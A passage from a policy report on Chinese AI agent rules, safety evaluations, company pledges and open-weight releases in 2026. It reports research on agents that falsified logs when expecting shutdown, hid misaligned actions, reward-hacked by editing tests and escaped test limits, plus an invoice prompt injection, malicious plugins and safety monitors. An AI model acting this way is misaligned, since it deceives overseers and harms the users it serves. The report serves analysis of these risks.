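It would not be the first standard on agent safety, since the China Software Industry Association (中国软件行业协会) published *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) that October, but an association's standard is voluntary. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agents consists of recommendations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026). It advises companies to consider what an agent can access, how independently it acts and whether its actions can be undone. The United States announced an initiative on agent standards in February, which ANSI's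 *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes as supporting industry-led standards. NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), joint guidance from May, offers advice to organisations.

Tse's claim therefore seems right if it refers only to a mandatory national standard written specifically for agents. Other binding laws can also apply to agents, as the European Union's AI Act does when someone uses an agent for a purpose the act regulates. China has only planned its standard, so another government could finish one first.

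### Identity codes and connected agents

China is moving faster on how agents identify themselves to each other. On 26 June 2026 the Standardization Administration presented seven technical documents on connecting agents, the GB/Z 185 series. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that they introduce a Chinese protocol through which agents can describe what they do, find each other, cooperate and use tools. One part gives each agent an identity code. If a shop's agent receives a fraudulent order from another agent, the code could help investigators find out who runs the agent that sent it.

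The documents are only guidance for now. The administration plans to make the identity code standards mandatory after organisations have tried them out, and SESEC expects that every agent operating in China may then need a code. Codes would help with accountability by showing whose agent was involved, but they would not control what the agent does. A foreign company might also have to adapt its product to a Chinese system before selling it there.

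TC260 published a draft security guide for AI agents on 29 July, covering how they interact with each other and with outside tools. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) describes it as extending Chinese rules beyond content and training data to systems that act on their own. The consultation closed two weeks later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026).

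The CAC has also promoted these ideas internationally. At the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, it and other organisations proposed a global initiative on trust and connections between agents. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) lists common standards, infrastructure, data protection and safety measures among the initiative's subjects. The initiative does not bind any government. SESEC thinks China will probably develop its protocols at home and then offer them to international standards bodies. If other countries adopted the protocols, their agents could work with Chinese ones, and Chinese companies would already meet the rules in those markets.

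### An office agent with access to email and payments

Suppose a trading firm in Ningbo receives 200 invoices a day by email and wants an agent to read them, match them to orders and pay them. The firm does not have to file, because only its own staff will use the agent. The table shows the status of each safeguard at the end of 2026. "Policy" means the May guidelines, which are aimed more at developers than at firms like this one.

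| Safeguard | What the firm would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Test the agent, close unneeded functions and check its plugins before installation | Recommended |
| Permissions | Let it read one mailbox and prepare payments, but not change suppliers' bank details | Recommended; mandatory version in preparation |
| Personal data | Follow the law when emails contain private information | Required |
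| Human approval | Have a person confirm risky payments | Policy; mandatory version in preparation |
| Logs | Record what the agent reads, decides and pays | Mandatory version in preparation |
| Shutdown | Be able to stop the agent and cut its access to the bank | Policy; mandatory version in preparation |
| Removal | Erase its data securely when the firm stops using it | Recommended |
| Identity code | Give the agent a code that others can check | Guidance; the government plans to make it mandatory |

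Most of the recommendations come from a practice guide that TC260 issued on 1 July, after a consultation in the first half of April. Practice guides are voluntary, although MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) says that this one "requires" assessments and strict permission controls. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes it as support for people and organisations that use agents. AIIA (2026), the industry alliance that CAICT manages, offers a similar self-check for agents like OpenClaw, based on trustworthy operation, controllable permissions and traceable risks.

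The assessment should include every plugin, because a bad plugin can make a safe agent unsafe. In tests summarised by AI Safety in China, researchers hid malicious code in plugins for coding agents. The attack succeeded 95 percent of the time across four models, compared with 11 percent for a cruder attack. Restricting the agent's permissions limits the damage from anything the assessment misses. For example, if the agent cannot change bank details, a false email cannot trick it into doing so.

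Human approval takes the most staff time. If a clerk spends two minutes on each of 200 payments, the checks take six hours and 40 minutes, and the firm saves almost nothing. If the clerk checks only new suppliers and unusually large sums, perhaps 15 payments a day, the work takes half an hour, but the firm accepts some risk on the other 185. The clerk will probably also read 15 cases more carefully than 200, so reviewing fewer payments can sometimes catch more problems.

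TC260's data security group has proposed a separate standard on how agents handle data, which would tighten some of these steps. The agent would have to pass checks at critical moments, such as using a tool or storing a memory, and a summary of a confidential email would need the same protection as the email. For high-impact work, including work for state bodies and critical infrastructure, two people might have to approve an action. The Ningbo firm probably wouldn't need two approvals unless the final text classifies automated payments as high-risk.

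The firm should keep the logs where the agent cannot edit them, because models in the China Mobile paper falsified theirs. It should also be able to shut the agent down from outside, for example by having the bank cancel the agent's credentials. Researchers at Tianjin University report that AIR, a system that detects an agent's failures and guides it through repairs, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in their tests. But AIR relies on the tools the agent already has, and none of them can make a recipient return the firm's money, so for payments, checks before an action matter more than the ability to stop the agent afterwards.

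## Evaluations of dangerous capabilities and company commitments

The Ningbo firm can restrict what its agent opens and pays, but without specialised tests it cannot tell whether the underlying model would write a working virus on request or hide a mistake from its operator. Filing does not include these tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, points to an interview with Zhang Linghan, who led one of the model AI laws. She explains that Chinese frontier regulation relies mainly on the ethics of researchers and on timely reports to the government, and does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

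China presents CnAISDA as its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, but *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found no sign that it was initially set up to test frontier models itself. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have done most of the testing, and their tests measure different things. Capability tests measure what a model can do, safeguard tests measure how often it refuses harmful requests, and behavioural tests look for harm that nobody requested. A very capable model may have strong safeguards, and a model that refuses every criminal request may still deceive its operator during legitimate tasks.

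### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024. The first version covered topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but an update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods. In a later round, all 15 models hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time. Ding wrote in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that he thought the benchmark was shrinking, but he corrected himself a few issues later after finding that CAICT had also run detailed tests of models that write software.

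Those July 2025 tests covered 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT published the full results that November. The testers asked the models to write programs from a description, rewrite existing programs and explain what a program does. They looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as help with malicious software. CAICT rated one model as "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

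The results on misuse were worse than "medium" suggests. According to AI Safety in China, people without expertise got functional attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of the more advanced attacks on their safeguards and resisted malicious rewriting tasks only 53.7 percent of the time. The newsletter concludes that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

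A safeguard that fails about a third of the time does little to stop a patient attacker, who can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − (1 − 0.327)⁵, or about 86 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a request once may refuse similar ones. Code that works in a test may also fail against a defended network.

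CAICT's overall grades are harder to use because they combine malfunctions with misuse. A company can't tell from a medium grade alone whether a model writes buggy code or helps criminals. Ding adds that CAICT withheld the names of the models in most of its reported results. A bank choosing between two Qwen models would learn that the family has a problem, but not which model to avoid. Withholding names probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it makes the results less useful to their customers.

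Other results in the same report have similar limits. CAICT says that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200 percent higher under "inducement attacks". The rate therefore tripled, but a rise from 1 to 3 percent is much less serious than one from 20 to 60. CAICT and Ant Group also tested DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and found sensitive material in 6 percent of the reasoning processes. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss this material, so developers have a specific problem to fix.

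For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The programme again covers the safety of coding models and adds tests on smartphones, development platforms and the use of agents to automate security work. Because registration is voluntary, companies with the weakest models have a reason not to take part.

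MIIT's second project is a safety benchmark. In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which the ministry leads, began recruiting companies and experts to help build it. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Software will test models with large numbers of altered inputs, and people will check for false statements, data leaks and ways around the safeguards.

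The new benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard for generative AI, so the centre is probably turning the filing requirements into a common test. This would solve a problem, since companies now write their own test questions. But it would add little on dangerous capabilities unless "value alignment" turns out to cover more than the standard does. CAICT observes that foreign evaluations focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

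### Shanghai AI Laboratory's warning and stop lines

The main exception came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a risk management framework for frontier AI with Concordia AI in July 2025, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The tests cover cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that proceeds without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between models.

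The framework has two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning and a red line marks a danger that the laboratory considers intolerable. Together they define three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may deploy the model routinely and keeps monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer strengthens the safeguards and controls who can use the model.
- **Red:** the developer suspends development, deployment or both.

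If a model can copy its own files to another computer when a tester tells it how, it might cross a yellow line for self-replication, and its developer would keep it away from systems with open network access. If the model found the computer by itself, copied its files there and kept running after the tester tried to stop it, the result would probably fall in the red zone. Under this scheme, a developer knows the consequence before seeing the score, so a commercial deadline has less influence on the decision.

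None of the models in the first evaluation crossed a red line, although some were in yellow zones. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls the evaluation a significant step forward, because Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to risks such as strategic deception. The laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that Chinese evaluations had moved closer to British and American ones in the risks they test and the methods they use.

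The red line has no legal force, and the framework so far binds only developers that adopt it. The laboratory cannot make Alibaba or DeepSeek suspend a model, and neither company has publicly agreed to follow the framework.

The laboratory also has its own version of the development and security formula. Its guiding principle, the "AI-45° Law", refers to a diagonal line on a graph of safety against capability, where the two rise at the same rate. The red zone is stricter than that principle because it requires a developer to stop even if this limits capability. The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, adds ways to reduce the risks from people who exploit a model and from models that get out of control.

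A related test shows how quickly reassuring results can become outdated. Researchers at the laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench to make cyber tests more realistic. They gave models several computers without saying which were vulnerable, rather than one computer with one known flaw, and added real defences. Seven frontier models completed some of the simple tasks but did much worse on the networks, and none got past defences such as web application firewalls, which block suspicious traffic to a website. The researchers concluded in late 2025 that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. By July 2026, a Chinese open-weight model had completed a simulated attack on a company network, although that network had no active defences.

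### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that repeats its evaluations, because a single round of tests cannot show whether models are becoming safer. The platform gives each model a Risk Index for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia also publishes the AI Safety in China newsletter, so its reports on the platform are not independent confirmation.

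Concordia's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that in the year before the platform's launch in late 2025, the index's "cumulative maximum", the highest score any model had reached so far, rose 31 percent in cyber offence, 38 percent in biological risks, 17 percent in chemical risks and 50 percent in loss of control. By definition, this maximum can never fall. It is a good measure of the danger from criminals, who can choose the most useful model, but it doesn't track progress well because many companies could improve their safeguards without changing it.

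The index evidently accounts for safeguards as well as capability. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low scores in all four domains, although they were among the most capable in the world. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then declined, including in cyber offence. Crediting safeguards makes sense for a model that people can use only through its developer's service, but the same score may be too favourable for an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove.

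In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, according to a summary of 29 May in AI Safety in China. One plausible technical reason is that a company can reduce misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but an agent that takes extra permissions during a legitimate task has received no dangerous request to refuse. Companies also have more reason to work on refusals, which regulators test and journalists can easily check.

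Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July. Its 12 August update reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The indices could rise even if safeguards improved, provided capabilities grew faster. A jump this large just after a version change may also come partly from harder or different tests, so comparing it directly with the 31 or 50 percent in the first report would be unwise.

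### Research on agents that misbehave

Concordia's finding on loss of control agrees with a group of Chinese papers from early 2026, including the one in which agents that expected a shutdown falsified their logs. A team around Yang Min, dean of computer science at Fudan University, studied how to run such experiments on a large scale. Building a test environment by hand makes it reliable but takes a long time. A language model can invent one quickly, but the environment may contradict itself, for instance by showing the agent a file that the agent has already deleted.

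The Fudan system, AutoControl Arena, builds its test environments using ordinary program code for whatever has to stay consistent, such as files, databases and tool results, and a language model for the flexible parts, such as messages from an imaginary colleague. When the team tested agents in these environments, the weaker ones caused harm through incompetence, while the stronger ones developed what the researchers call strategic concealment, disguising misaligned actions as legitimate behaviour.

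This result matters for every other evaluation because a tester who counts visible failures would see fewer in a stronger model and might conclude it was safer, when it had only become better at hiding them. The environments were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often models hide failures in a real office.

AgentDoG, a system from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, monitors an agent's actions, flags unsafe ones and identifies where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. If the Ningbo firm's agent were about to pay a stranger, a good diagnosis would be that an invoice contained a hidden instruction, the agent treated it as an order from its owner, and the firm could lose the money. A simple alarm would stop only that payment, but the diagnosis would let the firm block the supplier's messages.

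The laboratory released the monitor in three sizes of 4 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run cheaply alongside a larger agent. The researchers report that it beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at diagnosing why an agent went wrong. They built the benchmark themselves, using 500 human-verified interactions that involve about 1,575 tools. Developers often do best on their own tests, so an outside comparison would be more persuasive.

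Companies have described similar problems in their own models. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, by Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviews technical papers from Chinese laboratories. Some of the papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, or that crashed internal systems. None reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or causing an incident in someone else's systems.

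Colville traces much of this to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. A programming agent might, for example, edit the test that checks its work instead of fixing the program. In a June paper on how to reward such agents reliably, Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that reward hacking is inevitable when a model is trained hard towards an imperfect goal, and that no patch can remove it. OpenAI named reward hacking as a main reason that its agents attacked Hugging Face. Chinese developers use the same kind of training, so they have reason to worry too.

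Concordia's database contains more than 700 technical safety papers by Chinese authors from April 2023 to November 2025, or about 22 a month. That is enough to show that Chinese scientists do not ignore the subject. But the total is a poor measure of how much safer Chinese models are, because a paper counts the same whether a developer uses its method or nobody reads it, and a slightly better attack on chatbots counts as much as a method for detecting deception. The total also depends on what Concordia classifies as safety research.

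Where a paper's authors work is a better sign of practical influence. Tsinghua University and Tencent have recently written a paper together on risks that arise during training, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and ByteDance have written one on scientific uses of AI. Companies that help with the research at least know about the results, but it is harder to tell from a publication list whether they delay products because of them.

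### CAICT's ranking of loss of control

While these researchers were studying deceptive agents, CAICT was advising government and industry to focus on other risks. Its 58-page safety report of November 2025 ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Risks that are severe, likely and already present come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are common but less serious. Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most mental work) get "medium-low" priority. CAICT considers them very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

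There is a reasonable case for this, since an inspector can act today on a chatbot that reveals passport numbers, but nobody knows how to inspect a system that doesn't exist. An institute under an industrial ministry also has limited staff, and it found an existing danger when it measured coding models.

The first objection to the ranking is that its method counts the same fact twice. An immature technology is unlikely to cause harm soon, so a distant risk scores lower on both maturity and likelihood. Severity, meanwhile, appears to be only one of three criteria. Suppose a data leak does one unit of damage and happens every year, while a catastrophe does 100,000 units and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. The catastrophe's expected damage is 100 units a year, a hundred times that of the leak. These numbers are invented and real estimates would be very uncertain, but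 low probability alone is not enough reason to give the catastrophe a lower priority.

A second problem is that CAICT ties loss of control to AGI and self-awareness. It cites AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language as evidence of emerging self-awareness. This is weak evidence, because computers routinely exchange data in forms that people can't read. The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 and the Kimi K3 case in August showed that loss of control requires neither AGI nor self-awareness.

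CAICT wrote the report before these events, which show that a narrow form of loss of control is now both likely and technically mature. By CAICT's own formula, that form should move up the list, even if superintelligent machines remain a lower priority. Preparation also takes years, which is another reason not to wait for the likelihood to rise. AI Safety in China also described the report's omission of chemical, biological and nuclear risks as surprising, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed their importance in public.

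### What companies have promised

The December 2024 commitments, which CAICT's industry alliance organised, go further than CAICT's ranking. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, promised to use red-teaming to look for severe threats, to be open about their models' capabilities and limits, and to create internal structures for safety. The wording resembles that of the commitments international developers made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the time.

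A second version, named CnAISDA, followed in July 2025. According to AI Frontiers, it put slightly more weight on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks, but several important participants in the first round were missing, including DeepSeek. DeepSeek had done more than any other developer to make Chinese models famous. A company may stay out of a pledge because it objects to the content, dislikes publicity or is too small to spare the staff time.

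Most of the commitments concern procedures, so a company can keep them and still release an unsafe model. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that a user could get around DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards by asking again, according to Colville's newsletter, AI Under Heaven. DeepSeek had signed a safety pledge 19 months earlier. It might have done the promised red-teaming, found the weakness and released the model anyway, which the pledge does not forbid.

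The promise of openness is easier to check. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of them, and only nine had one at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. It did not count general claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

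The percentage somewhat overstates the problem, because the count starts three years before the pledge and a company that releases a model in six sizes may see no need for six safety reports. The companies may also have run tests that they kept private, and SemiAnalysis gives no comparable figure for American developers. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Most of these objections don't apply to that finding, since a single such report for one flagship model would have disproved it.

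Chinese companies have also been slow to say what they would do if a test went badly. The Seoul signatories promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, includes an undated list of 12 companies with published frontier safety policies. The list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese developer.

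Some Western companies are also silent about safety. For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Existential safety, which covers the most extreme risks, was the weakest category across the industry. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk, so it sets a demanding standard. Unlike the Chinese companies, some American companies publish long safety reports on their main models, which critics can then use against them.

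Chinese companies that want to be more open may also face official obstacles. Z.AI kept a public ledger of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said the ledger listed only flaws that were already public. It later took the ledger down and said future findings would appear through state vulnerability databases. Colville cites this as an example of how much disclosure depends on the government. He adds that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests and have no policy to protect whistleblowers.

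There were signs of change in October 2026, when AI Safety in China reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and new limits on what Moonshot's Kimi will do in offensive cyber work. A safety department would matter more than another signed pledge if it had the power to hold back a release, but much less if it only prepared filing documents.

### Foreign tests and the Chinese objection

Because Chinese companies publish little, much of the public evidence on their most capable models comes from foreign governments. The most detailed example is a July 2026 test of Kimi K3 by Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The table gives the scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

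| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited far enough to take full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 steps | 11 steps | 28.5 steps |

The first two rows come from ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed. The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeed in six or seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once someone directs it to do so and gives it access to the network.

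The same results can seem reassuring or alarming. The headline of Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, stresses the gap. A month earlier, Remler (2026) had argued in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, that such gaps distract from what Chinese systems can already do. He is right on this point, since a small company is no safer from Kimi K3 just because another model would be better at attacking it, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of the offensive work. The public versions of the American models do have safeguards against such work, but the testers switched these off to measure the models' full ability.

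Other American reports focus on safeguards. Just Security's *test standardize restrict chinese ai* counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025. In one, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all. Remler also cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

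Chinese officials reject this kind of evidence in general terms, as Wang Lihong of the CAC did in September when she complained of false test reports. Two other Chinese responses, neither of which disputed a test score, addressed the separate accusation that Chinese companies had trained their models on the answers of American ones. In July the foreign ministry opposed "politicizing and instrumentalizing" technology, as Gokce (2026) reports in *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, complained of groundless American claims in Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026).

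Chinese officials have some grounds for suspicion. CAISI belongs to the department that administers American export controls, and in its reports it criticises Chinese models for political bias as well as weak security. The Just Security article uses the results to argue for restrictions on Chinese AI. Some of the comparisons are also hard to judge. "Twelve times more likely" could mean 60 percent against 5 percent or 6 percent against 0.5 percent, and the second would be much less alarming. The joint report on Kimi K3 did not name the American models in its average, as Shen notes, so outsiders cannot fully repeat the comparison.

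These objections concern how the reports select and present their results. They do not show that the results are false, and Chinese sources support the main finding. CAICT found weak safeguards in coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and Beijing-based Concordia gave GPT and Claude models lower risk scores than several Chinese families. Neither organisation has an obvious reason to favour American companies. The Kimi K3 report also describes the Chinese model as much less capable than its rivals, a result that a smear campaign would be unlikely to publicise.

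China could also check the results more easily than the United States could check a Chinese report on a closed American model. Anyone with enough computing power can download Kimi K3, run ExploitBench and publish their own score. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the staff to do this and already uses British testing software. If its researchers got a very different result, Wang's complaint would deserve much more attention.

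## Releasing model weights openly

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, so a laboratory in Shanghai can check a British test of the model. A criminal can also download the weights, train the model to stop refusing requests, and run it on rented computers where Moonshot cannot monitor it. Few decisions in Chinese AI policy set development against security as directly as releasing weights, because a company cannot give them to every honest user without also giving them to malicious ones.

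ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese developers earned trust by publishing weights while still catching up with American companies, and that they gained users around the world but gave up revenue. Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI in his July 2026 speech. But most Chinese companies keep their training data and code private, so outsiders can test what an open-weight model does but may not be able to find out what data it was trained on.

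The national framework treats the permanence of released weights as a danger, but it also protects honest users. If an Indian bank has built its customer service on downloaded Qwen weights, neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can switch the model off. The bank would still have to worry about the next version. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists future releases, overseas deployment and commercial use as the uncertain points for Indian businesses.

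### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Beijing company, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It kept the base model of GLM-5.2, released in June, and focused on post-training, in which a developer trains a model already trained on language and code to carry out tasks. The model got better at cybersecurity during this stage faster than Z.ai had expected, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3*. Some improvement was to be expected, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

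Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the most sensitive functions under supervision. Other customers could use the model through Z.ai's coding products and its API, which lets outside software send requests to the model. My Big Plunge dates the API access to 14 August, while 聯合新聞網's *智譜GLM-5.3 API正式上線 下周開源權重、定價同上一代* says the API formally opened on 19 August, with the weights due on the 28th. ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) confirms that Z.ai published the weights after about two weeks.

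The delay therefore applied only to the weights. This order makes sense because Z.ai can watch for abuse, tighten filters quickly and close accounts on its own service. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and it acknowledged at the announcement that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

Z.ai appears to have made the decision itself. Neither Axios nor eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) mentions a regulator, and the filing procedure does not test cyber capability. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying open weights. Commercial pressure may make such a delay hard for Z.ai to repeat. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted by eWeek called the company's commercial footing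 "completely unsustainable".

Z.ai published much more about what the model could do than about how it decided the weights were safe to release. Besides benchmark scores, it reported on a search for vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects, carried out with security teams in China. The search found 2,436 after experts screened the results. Axios describes more than 1,000 of them as critical or high severity, while My Big Plunge and ilSoftware.it say 1,097 were medium to high.

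Axios, eWeek and ilSoftware.it report only the general purpose of the two weeks of safety work. They do not say which attacks Z.ai tried on its safeguards, what result would have made it wait longer, or who the partners were. According to 聯合新聞網, Z.ai had not disclosed the model's size when the API opened, although ilSoftware.it later reported about 744 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 came out during the period that SemiAnalysis reviewed, so it presumably also lacked a full set of public tests for dangerous capabilities.

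Two weeks was also a short time to repair the flaws. Z.ai said at the announcement that 53 of its findings, about 2 percent, were public and that it was keeping the rest confidential while it notified the affected projects. Security researchers commonly give a project about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If the projects needed that long, many of the flaws were still open when the weights came out, and a skilled attacker could have used GLM-5.3 to find some of them again, though without the expert teams Z.ai had to sort real flaws from false ones. Still, giving defenders more time before release might do more good than training the model further to refuse requests, since an attacker can undo that training but not a repair on someone else's computer.

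Z.ai kept some influence through its licence. *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, lists a custom licence, and ilSoftware.it reports that Z.ai requires a security review of companies that host the model for others if their revenue exceeds a threshold. Criminals will ignore this requirement, but running a model of this size takes expensive hardware, so many people will use it through a hosting company. A responsible host can monitor its customers much as Z.ai does.

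### How far behind the open models are

Z.ai's own figures, as reported by eWeek and My Big Plunge, show a much larger gap in attacking software than in finding its flaws.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: developing attacks on real vulnerabilities | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in a six-hour budget | 39 | 130 | 247 |

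This pattern slightly favours defenders, who have to find a flaw but can often fix it without a working attack. The advantage may not last, because Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score in about two months. The six-hour budget is adjusted for each model's speed, so it is not six hours of real time.

Z.ai, which sells GLM-5.3, reported the model's scores itself. However, its figure of 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 matches the British and American governments' July report, in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent. If the new score is equally accurate, GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3 by a wide margin at about a quarter of its size.

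In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. On that estimate, an ability that first appears in a closed American model in January would be available for anyone to download between May and August. Defenders can use those months to fix the vulnerabilities the closed model finds, but only if its developer gives them access. The estimate predates GLM-5.3, and American models have also improved since, so the gap may now be wider or narrower.

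The interval is much longer than Z.ai's two-week delay. Whether an open model's release suddenly increases danger therefore depends more on what defenders did in the preceding months than on the developer's final two weeks of tests.

### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Moonshot had released Kimi K3 a month before Z.ai's announcement. If Wagner is right, Moonshot did not publicly delay the weights for safety reasons. Kimi K3's safeguards had blocked none of the offensive work in the British and American tests. Testers have also reported that a Chinese open-weight model got around the limits of its test environment.

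Moonshot can apply its newer limits on offensive cyber work to its own service and to later models, but not to copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

Z.ai handled its release more carefully. It warned the public, gave some defenders early access and at least set aside time for tests. But by September anyone with enough computing power could run either model, and GLM-5.3 was the more capable of carrying out attacks, according to Z.ai's figures.

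### The October 2026 export controls

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026. It proposes adding 40 technologies to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, 23 of them in AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*) counts six AI technologies that the proposal would ban companies from exporting and 17 that would need a licence.

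The plan had been in preparation for some time. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* cites reports from July that regulators were discussing graded export controls on frontier models with leading Chinese companies. The plan also had a precedent in 2020, when Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

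Only one part took effect immediately, a requirement that companies register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the listed technologies. It also covers exports already under way. The public could comment on the rest until 15 November, according to IT之家. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the additions as a proposal.

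For a large model, the draft would require a licence to export the weights, the source code, the architecture design or the methods that make training and use more efficient. The model has to meet only one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer, to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised measure, such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

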